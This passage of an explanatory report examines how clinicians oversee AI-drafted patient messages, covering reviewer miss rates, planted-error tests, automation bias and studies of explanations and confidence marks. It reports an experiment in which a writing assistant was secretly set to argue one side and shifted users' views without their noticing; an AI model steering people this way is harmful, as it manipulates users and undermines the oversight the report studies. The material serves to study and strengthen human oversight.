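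Much of a reviewer's self-control depends on working conditions. Exhaustion weakens it, and so does work uneventful enough to make an ordinary person's mind wander. A clinic can limit how many drafts each reviewer gets per hour. If a proper check takes 90 seconds, a doctor can do 40 an hour, so a clinic that gives her 100 has in effect decided that she won't check most of them properly. When the EDPS restates the four conditions, it replaces self-control with agency, the ability to override the system when appropriate. This shifts attention from the reviewer's state of mind to what her employer allows, and a clinic needs to attend to both.

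Software can do least to ensure that the human overseer has fitting intentions. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy and many employees processed notices without proper review. A clinic creates a milder version of the same incentive if it ranks doctors by replies per hour or sets a target for the utilisation rate. Doctors also have a conflict of their own, because they are checking the tool while trying to empty their inboxes. The AI Act contains little about intentions, so a requirements document that follows its wording can easily omit this condition.

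### Which messages people review, and who else is watching

A clinic with thousands of messages may not be able to read each one carefully. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026), a paper on intelligent user interfaces, proposes using automated checks to select the texts that a person must review. In its example, a language model writes medication instructions after a consultation, including for people with cognitive disabilities or low vision. The software compares the text with the structured medication data and measures its readability. A person must review the instructions before they go out if the dose or timing conflicts with the data, a warning about a known contraindication is missing, or the text is too hard for its reader.

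The system logs which check flagged a problem, in which passage, and what kind of reviewer must resolve it. A medical expert judges correctness, an accessibility specialist judges whether the presentation suits the reader, and patients report whether they understand the text. This turns "a competent person reviews the message" into a routing rule that a developer can build and an auditor can inspect. Jerry and colleagues have implemented the design but report no user study. The design's obvious weakness is that a faulty text that passes every automated check goes out without anyone reading it.

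People who do review may also misunderstand their job. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave twelve people with grading experience 20 minutes to check 82 student answers that an AI system had already graded, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Most participants began by regrading everything and found this inefficient, and some called it frustrating or boring. When they sketched better interfaces, all four workshop groups added ways to sort or group the answers, for example to find borderline fails or low-confidence grades. Two groups removed the accept-or-reject choice for individual tests because people were tempted to go back to grading when they had it.

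A drafting assistant for doctors should not copy that last idea, because each patient receives one reply and the doctor counts as its sender only if she approves that particular text. Sorting would transfer well, though. The inbox could put drafts that mention medicines at the start of a session, when the doctor is fresh. The workshops collected opinions and sketches but did not measure how many wrong grades people caught, so they offer ideas for controls but no evidence that the controls work.

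The framework by Gaube and colleagues has three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone reads individual messages. In systemic oversight, someone studies patterns across many messages and has the tool changed. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. If a doctor corrects the same missing warning every week, she protects her own patients, but the tool keeps leaving the warning out of her colleagues' drafts until someone with authority over the tool hears about it. A "report this draft" button is therefore a useful control only if someone is assigned to read the reports.

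The EDPS also recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The second person can check the first one's verdict, or both can judge without seeing each other's answers. But when Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. Separate judgements should reduce this risk, since neither person can rely on the other's check. They also double the work, so most organisations will review a sample of messages instead. Sampling finds errors after messages have been sent, so it helps future patients more than those who received them.

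### A review duty with a form to fill in

A hospital in Brescia, Italy, is testing a much more exact version of "a doctor reviews the text". *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* (Pelizzari, Savardi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. The hospital plans to enrol 200 patients from its kidney and heart units. For each patient, an AI system writes a plain-language supplement to the official discharge report, using that report, a transcript of the discharge conversation and a score for how well the patient understands health information.

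The treating physician reads the supplement before the patient does and classifies it as suitable, suitable with minor corrections, or not suitable. Patients never receive a document in the last group. The physician also records every error found under one of seven headings:

- factual errors, such as a wrong dose
- omissions, such as a missing warning about side effects
- hallucinations, meaning content that the source documents don't support
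- linguistic issues, including simplifications that make an instruction unsafe
- contradictions within the text or with its sources
- presentation errors, such as an illogical order
- formatting errors

Each error gets a severity score from 1 to 5. The form also includes a field for whether the fault may have come from the discharge report or the conversation, which separates the model's mistakes from mistakes in its input. In the ibuprofen reply, the missing blood thinner would be an omission with a high severity score. A log entry with only "approved with edits" would not distinguish that omission from a punctuation fix.

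The form counts only the errors that physicians find, so it cannot show how many they miss. To check for missed errors, a panel of clinical experts who took no part in the first review will independently examine a sample after about 30%, 60% and 100% of the planned documents. The panel may also overlook errors, but its findings will be better evidence of the quality of the first review than the physicians' own forms. Pelizzari and colleagues set no error rate at which the study must stop, because no benchmark exists for this kind of system, but they will reassess the system if severe or recurrent errors appear. Data collection began on 29 May 2026, and the protocol contains no results.

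### How many errors reach patients

A clinic can estimate the number of faulty replies that get through review by multiplying four quantities:

*delivered errors = drafts × utilisation rate × error rate × miss rate*

Here the error rate is the share of drafts that contain a harmful error. Suppose a large health system's tool produces 1,000 drafts a day, doctors use 20% of them, 5% contain a harmful error, and doctors miss half of those. These numbers are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic:

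*1,000 × 0.20 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 5 a day*

Doctors start from 200 drafts a day, ten of which are faulty. They correct five of those but send the other five uncorrected. Over 250 working days, that comes to 1,250 faulty replies.

The framework by Gaube and colleagues came out of a seminar. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, proposes comparing an AI system's performance with and without oversight. In this example, review reduces the number of faulty replies from ten to five. A chatbot that sent all 1,000 messages by itself, with the same error rate, would deliver 50 faulty ones.

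The formula is exact if the error rate is measured on the drafts doctors actually use and the miss rate on the faulty drafts among them. Clinics will seldom have such figures. They are more likely to take the error rate from a test of all drafts and the miss rate from a separate experiment. Multiplying those rates assumes that doctors use faulty drafts as often as sound ones, and that their miss rate does not change with the number of errors or the number of drafts they read.

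Both assumptions are doubtful. Doctors may discard many bad drafts at first sight. If they used only 10% of the faulty drafts, 2.5 errors a day would reach patients instead of five. The second assumption could fail in a way that lets more errors through, because people pay less attention when errors are rare. Suppose a better tool cuts the error rate from 5% to 1%, and the miss rate then rises from 50% to 80%. Patients would receive 1.6 errors a day, so a fivefold improvement in the tool would reduce the errors that reach them by only about two thirds.

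A fatal omission and a slightly wrong date also count equally in the total, so a clinic should calculate the total separately for each level of severity. Five a day is an average, and if an update stops the tool from reading medication lists, many patients could receive the same error in one afternoon.

Within these limits, the formula can help a clinic choose between designs. Under selective review of the kind Jerry and colleagues propose, if automated checks flag 80% of faulty drafts, the other 20% go out unread. If reviewers miss half of the flagged errors, the combined miss rate is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.50, or 60%, which is worse than the 50% missed when doctors read everything. If a lighter workload lowers the reviewers' miss rate to 25%, the combined rate falls to 40%. Selective review is better here only if reviewers miss fewer than 37.5% of the errors they are shown.

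### Testing a reviewer with planted errors

The miss rate is the hardest of the four numbers to get, and ordinary records don't show it. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, but that figure alone doesn't show how many of the recommendations they followed were wrong.

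Threat Image Projection, used in airport security, inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. The EDPS recommends it as a model for keeping reviewers alert. A clinic could do the same by mixing drafts with known errors, written for invented patients, in with the real ones. The software would have to block the test replies when the doctor pressed "send".

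The number of planted errors determines how much the clinic can conclude from a perfect score. If a doctor's true miss rate is *p*, the chance that she catches all *n* planted errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 29 errors and a miss rate of 10%, that chance is 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%, and it is lower for higher miss rates. If she catches all 29, the clinic can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 10%. With 28 errors the chance is 5.2%, which is just above the 5% limit for that confidence level.

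Stricter claims require testing the doctor on many more errors. Showing a miss rate below 5% takes 59 catches in a row, and below 1% takes 299. If she misses one error out of 29, she can claim only a miss rate below about 15%, and she would need to catch 45 out of 46 to get back under 10%. The clinic has to set the number of errors in advance, because a doctor who keeps retaking the test until she catches every error will eventually succeed.

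This calculation assumes that every planted error is equally hard to catch, that catching one doesn't affect the next, and that planted errors resemble real ones. Wrong doses are easy to plant and fairly easy to spot, so a test made up of them would overstate how well the reviewer catches real errors. A fair test also needs omissions, in roughly the proportion found in real drafts, which could be estimated from a record like the one in Brescia. If the 29 errors are spread over ten doctors, the result describes the group, and one doctor may miss many more errors than it suggests.

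A doctor who rejects every draft will catch all 29 planted drafts, so the clinic must also count how often she rejects or needlessly rewrites sound ones. The test also probably makes doctors more careful, because they meet more errors. This is good for patients while the test runs, but the miss rate may rise when it stops. The clinic can avoid this by running the test continuously at a low rate. At one planted draft per working day, a doctor would complete a set of 29 in about six weeks.

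Staff should know that the testing programme exists, but not which drafts are part of it. The EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats for failures of the whole system. If most doctors miss the same planted omission, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness.

### The requirements in one table

The table applies this to the clinic. The threshold in the first row is an illustration, since neither the AI Act nor AB 3030 sets one.

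| Principle | Requirement | Control | Measure | Accountable role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | A clinician compares every draft that mentions a medicine with the current medication list | List beside the draft, and no sending without her action | Miss rate on planted errors below 10%, at 95% confidence | Medical director |
| Human oversight | Reviewers have the time and authority to reject drafts | Hourly limit, and rejection without a written reason | Drafts per reviewer per hour, and rejection rates for faulty and sound drafts | Clinic manager |
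| Transparency | Patients learn of the AI's role before they rely on a reply | Line at the top of the message | Share of test readers who notice and understand it | Head of patient communication |
| Explainability | Reviewers can trace each clinical statement to its source | Link from the statement to the record | Share of sampled links that support the statement | Product lead at the provider |
| Accountability | The clinic can reconstruct who approved which text | Log of the draft, the edits and the reviewer | Share of sampled replies that an auditor can reconstruct | Compliance officer |

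### Does measurement invite box-ticking?

The EDPS calls for standard metrics because it fears that oversight will otherwise become a "mere procedural formality". But filling in such a table can also become a formality if a clinic's staff don't ask whether patients are any safer.

How serious this danger is depends on what the clinic measures. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements*, expect compliance tests to range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works in a particular setting. A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the software displays the medication list. It is cheap, but a clinic can pass even if its doctors never look at the medication list. An experiment shows whether doctors catch the error and, if they don't, where to improve the design.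 However, it needs people who can run user studies, and few clinics employ any.

The planted-error requirement is one of the more experimental ones, and a clinic can't meet it just by buying software. A clinic could still cheat by planting obvious errors, warning the staff, or testing only its most careful doctor. Someone outside the team should therefore choose the errors, and the clinic should report every run, including the bad ones. The EDPS describes a similar proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, which includes rotating the people who audit oversight and publishing test results. A second clinician can also check a sample of sent replies. If doctors catch nearly every planted error but the second clinician keeps finding real ones, the planted errors are too easy.

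These precautions answer only part of the objection. Doctors who know that the clinic tests for medication errors may check the doses but skim the rest, and so miss that a reply doesn't address what the patient was worried about. The test is also slow in small practices. Two doctors who use a handful of drafts a day would need months to get through 29 planted errors each, unless fakes made up a large share of their inbox. The provider could pool the test across many practices, but the result would then describe the average doctor and might not apply to either of these two.

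## Experiments on whether people catch errors in AI drafts

The planted-error test has a close precedent in primary care. Biro and colleagues (npj Digital Medicine, 2025) gave 20 doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area a simulated task with 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI draft that the doctor could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

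- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that put a child's symptoms down to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood

For each of the four faulty drafts in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to correct the error adequately. The average doctor missed about two thirds of the drafts, and only one corrected all four. At that rate, six or seven of the ten daily faulty replies in the earlier worked example would reach patients, rather than five.

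Only five doctors caught the problem in the child's case, where the reply was dangerous because of what it left out. But at least 13 also missed the misspelt medicine, which was visible in the text. Some of them may have seen it and thought it harmless. Others probably weren't reading closely enough to catch either kind of error.

For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent it unedited. At least four more per draft must therefore have changed something else but left the error in. A clinic that treats an edit as proof of review would count those edited replies as checked.

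The sample is small, so if 13 of 20 doctors miss an error, the true miss rate for that error could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Four errors are also too few to estimate any one doctor's miss rate well. Even the doctor who caught all four could have a true miss rate of just over 50%. By the same calculation, a doctor would have to catch 29 errors in a row to show a miss rate below 10%.

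It is hard to say whether doctors would be better or worse at catching errors at work than in a simulation. They may read more carefully when they know the patient and are liable for the advice. But 22% of the drafts contained a serious error, which is probably more than a tool in actual use produces, and doctors may be less alert when errors are rarer. Biro and colleagues suspected that attention had slipped even at the 22% rate, because most of the drafts were sound.

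Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. These ratings are poor evidence of safety, because a doctor who hasn't noticed an error has no reason to rate the draft lower. Hospital staff surveys about drafting tools will have the same problem.

### Doctors with and without a draft

All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show whether they would have answered better without them. *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compares replies written with and without drafts. It is also the source of the earlier figure that about 7% of GPT-4's drafts risked severe harm or death. In 2023, six radiation oncologists in Boston first answered the simulated messages unaided, then edited GPT-4's drafts into replies they would be willing to send.

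The doctors saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of their 156 assessments, and a risk of death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the patient's problem was, as two of the four drafts in Biro's test did.

The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The edited replies also resembled the drafts in content and differed from what the doctors wrote unaided. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to include instructions to come in, and more likely to include general education and self-care advice.

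Doctors also agreed with each other more when they had a draft. Their agreement rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Chen and colleagues worried that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to phrase their own. If so, a draft that underrates the urgency of a symptom would lead several doctors to the same mistake. The researchers planted no errors in the drafts, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors miss them. Doctors' tendency to follow the draft reflects how people read, so that finding is probably less outdated than the harm figure.

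Wrong suggestions can also make experts perform worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. Reading a scan is a different task from checking a letter, and 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is a high rate, but the result suggests that a clinic can't rely on seniority alone to catch AI errors.

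AI drafts can still have a net benefit if most of them are right. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one surgeon wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third typed instructions for the model to revise its draft. Other surgeons in the study rated the answers without knowing which method had produced them. They rated 14 of the unaided answers as harmful, compared with seven of the directly edited answers and five of those revised by instruction. Editing a draft directly also cut the average time per answer from 52 seconds to 28.

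The surgeons changed 34 of the 144 drafts they could edit directly. One surgeon would have told the patient to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in the model's advice to wait one week because it was "not completely wrong", and the patient received that advice under his name. This would not count as a miss in a test that plants errors in drafts.

Two features of the study limit how much its result challenges Biro's. The unaided answers averaged only 90 characters, so the raters were often comparing a single line with a paragraph and may have marked the line down for what it left out. The questions were also general, such as whether to rest after surgery, so the answers didn't depend on the patient's record and a draft couldn't go wrong by ignoring a blood thinner. A draft probably makes a hurried doctor's answer to a standard question safer, but the case for using one is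 much weaker when the right answer depends on a single detail in the chart.

Research on newer models has examined their output more than the people who check it. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that Grolleau and colleagues (2026) found invented content in 2 of 100 clinical summaries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and omissions in 25. Only one summary carried a risk of moderate harm. If that pattern holds for replies to patients, reviewers will see fewer false statements, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be omissions.

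Clinicians can also protect patients by discarding bad drafts. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafts from Stanford's patient portal. It found 0.27 errors per draft among those that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians mostly avoided drafts with obvious errors, such as a wrong name or a reply that didn't answer the question. Subtler errors, including failures to escalate a case or to tell the patient when to seek help, made up a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used. The checker itself misses many errors, so these rates are uncertain.

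### The dictated notes behind a hopeful figure

The most encouraging result on human review comes from dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes up medical consultations, states that human review cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which took 217 notes that doctors had dictated in 2016 and compared each version with the audio. The percentages are shares of notes with at least one clinically significant error. Two different groups of people reviewed the notes.

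| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Such errors in total |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition output | 138 of 217 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist | 32 of 217 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 of 217 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the clinically significant errors, leaving 41. If no new errors were introduced at signing, the doctors missed about 51% of those, which is not far from the two thirds missed in Biro's simulation. The 7.8% figure therefore shows what transcriptionists followed by a doctor can achieve, and it shouldn't reassure clinics where only a doctor checks the draft.

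The transcriptionists' task was easier because they had a recording to check the text against and correcting it was their job. The raw text also contained more than seven errors per 100 words, so it was obviously unfinished. The doctors received nearly clean text, with about one clinically significant error in every five notes.

Some doctors seem not to have read the notes at all. Transcriptionists mark words they can't make out so that the doctor can fill them in, and 16 of the signed notes still contained those marks. In three, the missing word was clinically significant. These doctors had dictated the notes themselves and knew what they had meant to say, an advantage that a doctor reading an AI draft doesn't have.

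The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment outside medicine in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work and when they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI output that is harder to verify.

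A doctor checking the ibuprofen reply could compare the draft with a medication list, much as the transcriptionists compared theirs with the recording. The list would probably help less than the recording did, because the recording contained every word of the correct note, while a medication list doesn't contain the correct reply.

### Suggestions that change what people write

A wrong dose can be checked against the right one, but a slanted draft may change what its sender says without containing a false statement. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. As the others typed, they saw suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue one side.

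People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and an assistant that opposed social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. This was a small shift, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

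Laziness explains only part of the effect, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose views the suggestions opposed, 30% said the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with only 10% of those whose views the suggestions supported.

Two later preregistered experiments with 2,582 people again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, according to the preprint *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. The study appeared in Science Advances in March 2026. Its topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift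 on Societal Issues*, reports that most participants were unaware of the bias.

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how AI suggestions influence what people write. They replayed writing sessions to 19 participants and asked what they had been thinking, and they analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before people had worked out what they wanted to say. Writers then judged whether they agreed with the suggestion and built on it, so the suggestion in effect determined the topic. Ideas from the suggestions appeared in the finished posts even when writers had not accepted the suggested text.

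Being able to edit a draft doesn't help much if the draft has already shaped what the person thinks it should say. A complaints officer whose drafts always defend the company could honestly approve each one while gradually becoming less open to the customer's side. The participants nevertheless felt in full control because they could always edit the text, and organisations give the same reason for treating drafting assistants as safe.

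That example goes beyond what the experiments tested. The researchers made their assistants much more one-sided than a normal product, recruited paid volunteers online, and surveyed them soon after they wrote. An officer who answers the same kind of complaint every day may have firmer views and be harder to influence. But a drafting assistant proposes a whole message, and *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of predictive text, cites earlier research in which longer suggestions had more influence on the opinions people expressed.

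### Tests of possible remedies

Warnings are the easiest remedy to add, but they failed against slanted suggestions in the experiments published in Science Advances. The researchers told some participants, before or after writing, that the AI was biased. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Warnings may work better when the AI is openly arguing with someone. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in conversation when people thought it was politically biased. A drafting assistant doesn't argue with its user, which may be why people resist it less. A line such as "AI drafts may contain errors" above the doctor's text box would therefore probably do little.

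Slowing people down has some indirect support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists slow, deliberate thinking among the possible remedies for automation bias. In the social media experiment, people who finished in under 160 seconds moved 0.38 points towards the model's view on a scale from −1 to 1, while those who took four to six minutes still moved 0.20. Participants were not assigned a pace, so the slower writers may simply have been harder to sway. A forced ten-second pause before "send" would give a doctor time to check the medication list but no reason to do it, and she might use the time for another message.

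There is better evidence for asking people to commit to an answer first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, summarises earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it. This supports having the doctor answer a medicine question before the draft appears. The doctor probably has to answer the same question that the draft addresses, because the Boston oncologists had all answered messages unaided before they edited any drafts, and their edited replies still became more like the drafts.

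Highlighting the claims in a draft that need checking would make review easier, which should help if effort is part of the problem. But highlighting can't mark a missing warning, and it might draw the doctor's attention away from the omission. Making corrections easier could also help. The Indian surgeons changed 35% of the drafts when they could type an instruction such as "remove the first sentence", compared with 24% when they had to edit the text themselves, and their colleagues rated the results as slightly less harmful. However, the method sometimes introduced new errors, and the drafts they revised took 85 seconds on average, longer than writing an answer from scratch.

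A second AI system can also check the draft. Chen and colleagues at Stanford gave their checker the patient's message, the draft and up to five similar past messages with clinicians' replies. They compared its findings with a physician's on 100 messages. It found 59 (58%) of the 102 specific errors the physician had identified and raised 75 false alarms. Without the past replies, it found only 29%. Its main weakness was local procedure, such as which requests a department handles by phone, because clinics often don't write those rules down.

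Software scored higher on dictation errors. Zhou (2019) reported 81% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms avoided, compared with 50% for the Stanford checker. The tasks differ, since a misheard word often makes a sentence odd, while a reply that lacks a safety warning still reads well.

The Stanford checker catches only 58% of errors, so doctors should not use it to choose which drafts to read. Even if they corrected everything it flagged, the other 42% of errors would go out unseen, only a modest improvement on a doctor who reads every draft and misses half. It would be more useful alongside full review, although the Stanford team did not test whether doctors catch more errors with its help. They might catch fewer of the errors it misses, because automation bias includes overlooking problems that a machine failed to flag, and a tired doctor could easily assume that an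 unflagged draft is correct.

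## Experiments on whether explanations improve oversight

Explanations might help doctors catch more errors in AI-drafted messages, but this depends on the kind of explanation. The software can describe how it works in general, link its statements to sources, mark uncertain passages, or give a reason for what it wrote, and each of these lets the doctor check something different.

| Explanation | Example for the ibuprofen draft | What the doctor can check | What stays open |
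|---|---|---|---|
| Description of how the tool works | "Drafts use the patient's message and the notes from the last three visits" | Whether the tool had access to the medication list | Whether this draft is right |
| Link to a source | "With food" links to a drug leaflet | Whether the source exists and supports the statement | What the draft leaves out |
| Mark of uncertainty | "Up to a week" appears in red | Which passage to read first | Whether that passage is wrong, and whether the unmarked ones are right |
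| Stated reason | "Ibuprofen suits mild joint pain" | Whether the argument is medically sound | Whether this reason produced the draft |

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an explanation of why an answer is correct from an explanation of how the model arrived at it. Chatbots normally give the first kind. But when 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, nine took its supporting details as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that idea.

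### Telling people how the assistant works

Safety engineers generally expect people to supervise a machine better if they understand how it works, and studies of pilots and drivers support this. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on writing assistants. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave each up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers had it put one spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

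Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it works, including how a language model generates suggestions and how the software filters them. The second group did learn from the explanation, since they scored higher on a quiz about the system.

The better-informed group's letters contained more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, although the researchers had expected fewer. The two groups' averages differed by about two thirds of a standard deviation (an effect size of 0.67). With 24 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.25. Human raters found no difference in relevance, flow or tone.

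The log of accepted suggestions is consistent with this result. Of the suggestions the better-informed group accepted, 22.6% were faulty, compared with 14.6% for the other group, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.084). The difference in faulty suggestions accepted per word of the letter was statistically significant. Random choice would have given 40% faulty suggestions, so both groups avoided some of them.

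The better-informed group also rated the assistant easier to use, at 4.38 out of 5 compared with 3.88 (effect size 0.60), but the difference did not pass the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing five ratings at once. The groups felt equally in control of their letters.

Rismani and colleagues suggest overtrust as a plausible but unproven reading. The explanation may have made the system seem competent, so people relied on it too much. The video's content may have contributed, since viewers who hear that software filters the suggestions could easily assume that it filters out mistakes. The better-informed writers may also have paid more attention to a suggestion's meaning than to its spelling.

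There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. In the eight-person pilot, the difference was reversed, with faulty suggestions making up 11% of those accepted by people who knew how the system worked and 22% of those accepted by the others. In the main study, 16 of the 24 people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the long one, and Grammarly counts the writer's own mistakes along with the assistant's. When the researchers accounted for native language, the difference in accepted faulty suggestions per word was no longer significant (p = 0.073). They report no such check for the errors in the finished letters.

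The experiment therefore gives weak evidence that such explanations do harm, and no support for relying on them. A clinic that trains its doctors on how language models work shouldn't assume that they will then catch more errors. The experiment didn't test training on the particular mistakes a tool makes, such as ignoring the medication list.

### Supporting details, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues followed their think-aloud study with a preregistered experiment on 308 people. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of supporting details, three links to sources, both, or neither.

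| What came with the answer | People who agreed when Theta was right | People who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Supporting details | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column corresponds to a reviewer's miss rate. Supporting details raised it, and sources lowered it by ten percentage points. The rates are far too high to apply to doctors, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. The direction of the changes is more informative than the rates. A paragraph of supporting details made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct, whereas sources helped them distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

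Adding supporting details to the sources undid most of the benefit on wrong answers but improved results on right ones. Which format is better overall depends on how often the assistant is right. If that share is *a*, people reach the correct answer this often:

*sources only: 0.734a + 0.318(1 − a)*

*sources and details: 0.799a + 0.231(1 − a)*

The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57, so with any reasonably good assistant, people would get more answers right if they saw both. But this treats a missed error and a needlessly rejected answer as equally bad. If 950 of 1,000 answers are right, showing sources alone instead of both would prevent about four misses but cause about 62 more needless rejections. It would be the better choice only if one miss did more harm than about 14 needless rejections, which is plausible when the error is a dangerous dose but unlikely when it is a wrong opening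 time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked on a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful, and even they went along with the wrong answer in most cases. Participants in the think-aloud study opened sources much more often, perhaps because a researcher was watching. The links in the experiment were also real and relevant. A tool that cites pages that don't support its text could make a bad draft look well researched.

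People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so. In the one about Brazil, the country had more than two thirds of the continent's people, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight such contradictions. The ibuprofen draft is consistent in itself but conflicts with the patient's record, so the software would have to compare the two.

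### Marking the uncertain passages

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four of which were wrong. One group saw plain answers, and a second saw a single confidence score for each answer. A third saw a diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score. The fourth saw uncertain words shaded red, which seems an obvious way to direct a busy reader's attention.

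None of the marks made people more accurate. The group with plain answers got 65.7% right, and the other three got between 61.7% and 64.8%. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73.0% of the time, compared with 67.4%). The diagram made people check less for themselves. They clicked on links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group with plain answers, and searched the web less. One participant saw no need to verify because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

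The way the software calculates the shading may explain part of this. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software shades low-probability words red. But a word can have a low probability because several synonyms would also fit, and a false statement can have a high probability and go unshaded. Readers who assume that unshaded text is correct will then trust the false statement. Villavicencio and colleagues add that models are often overconfident even when they are wrong, and that the questions may have been too hard for any hint to help participants.

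Confidence marks may work better if they also tell the reader what to do. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people read long AI answers and mark whatever seemed doubtful. The readers questioned single words and details, whole paragraphs, or how two facts fitted together. When they knew little about the subject, they often felt unsure about the whole text. The researchers then built a tool that groups and ranks the uncertain points and gives each one some context and options for responding. In a test with 18 people who had limited time to verify a text, the tool made checking more efficient and less tiring than plain confidence marks did. The test doesn't show whether either version is better than no marks.

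### Testing whether stated reasons are faithful

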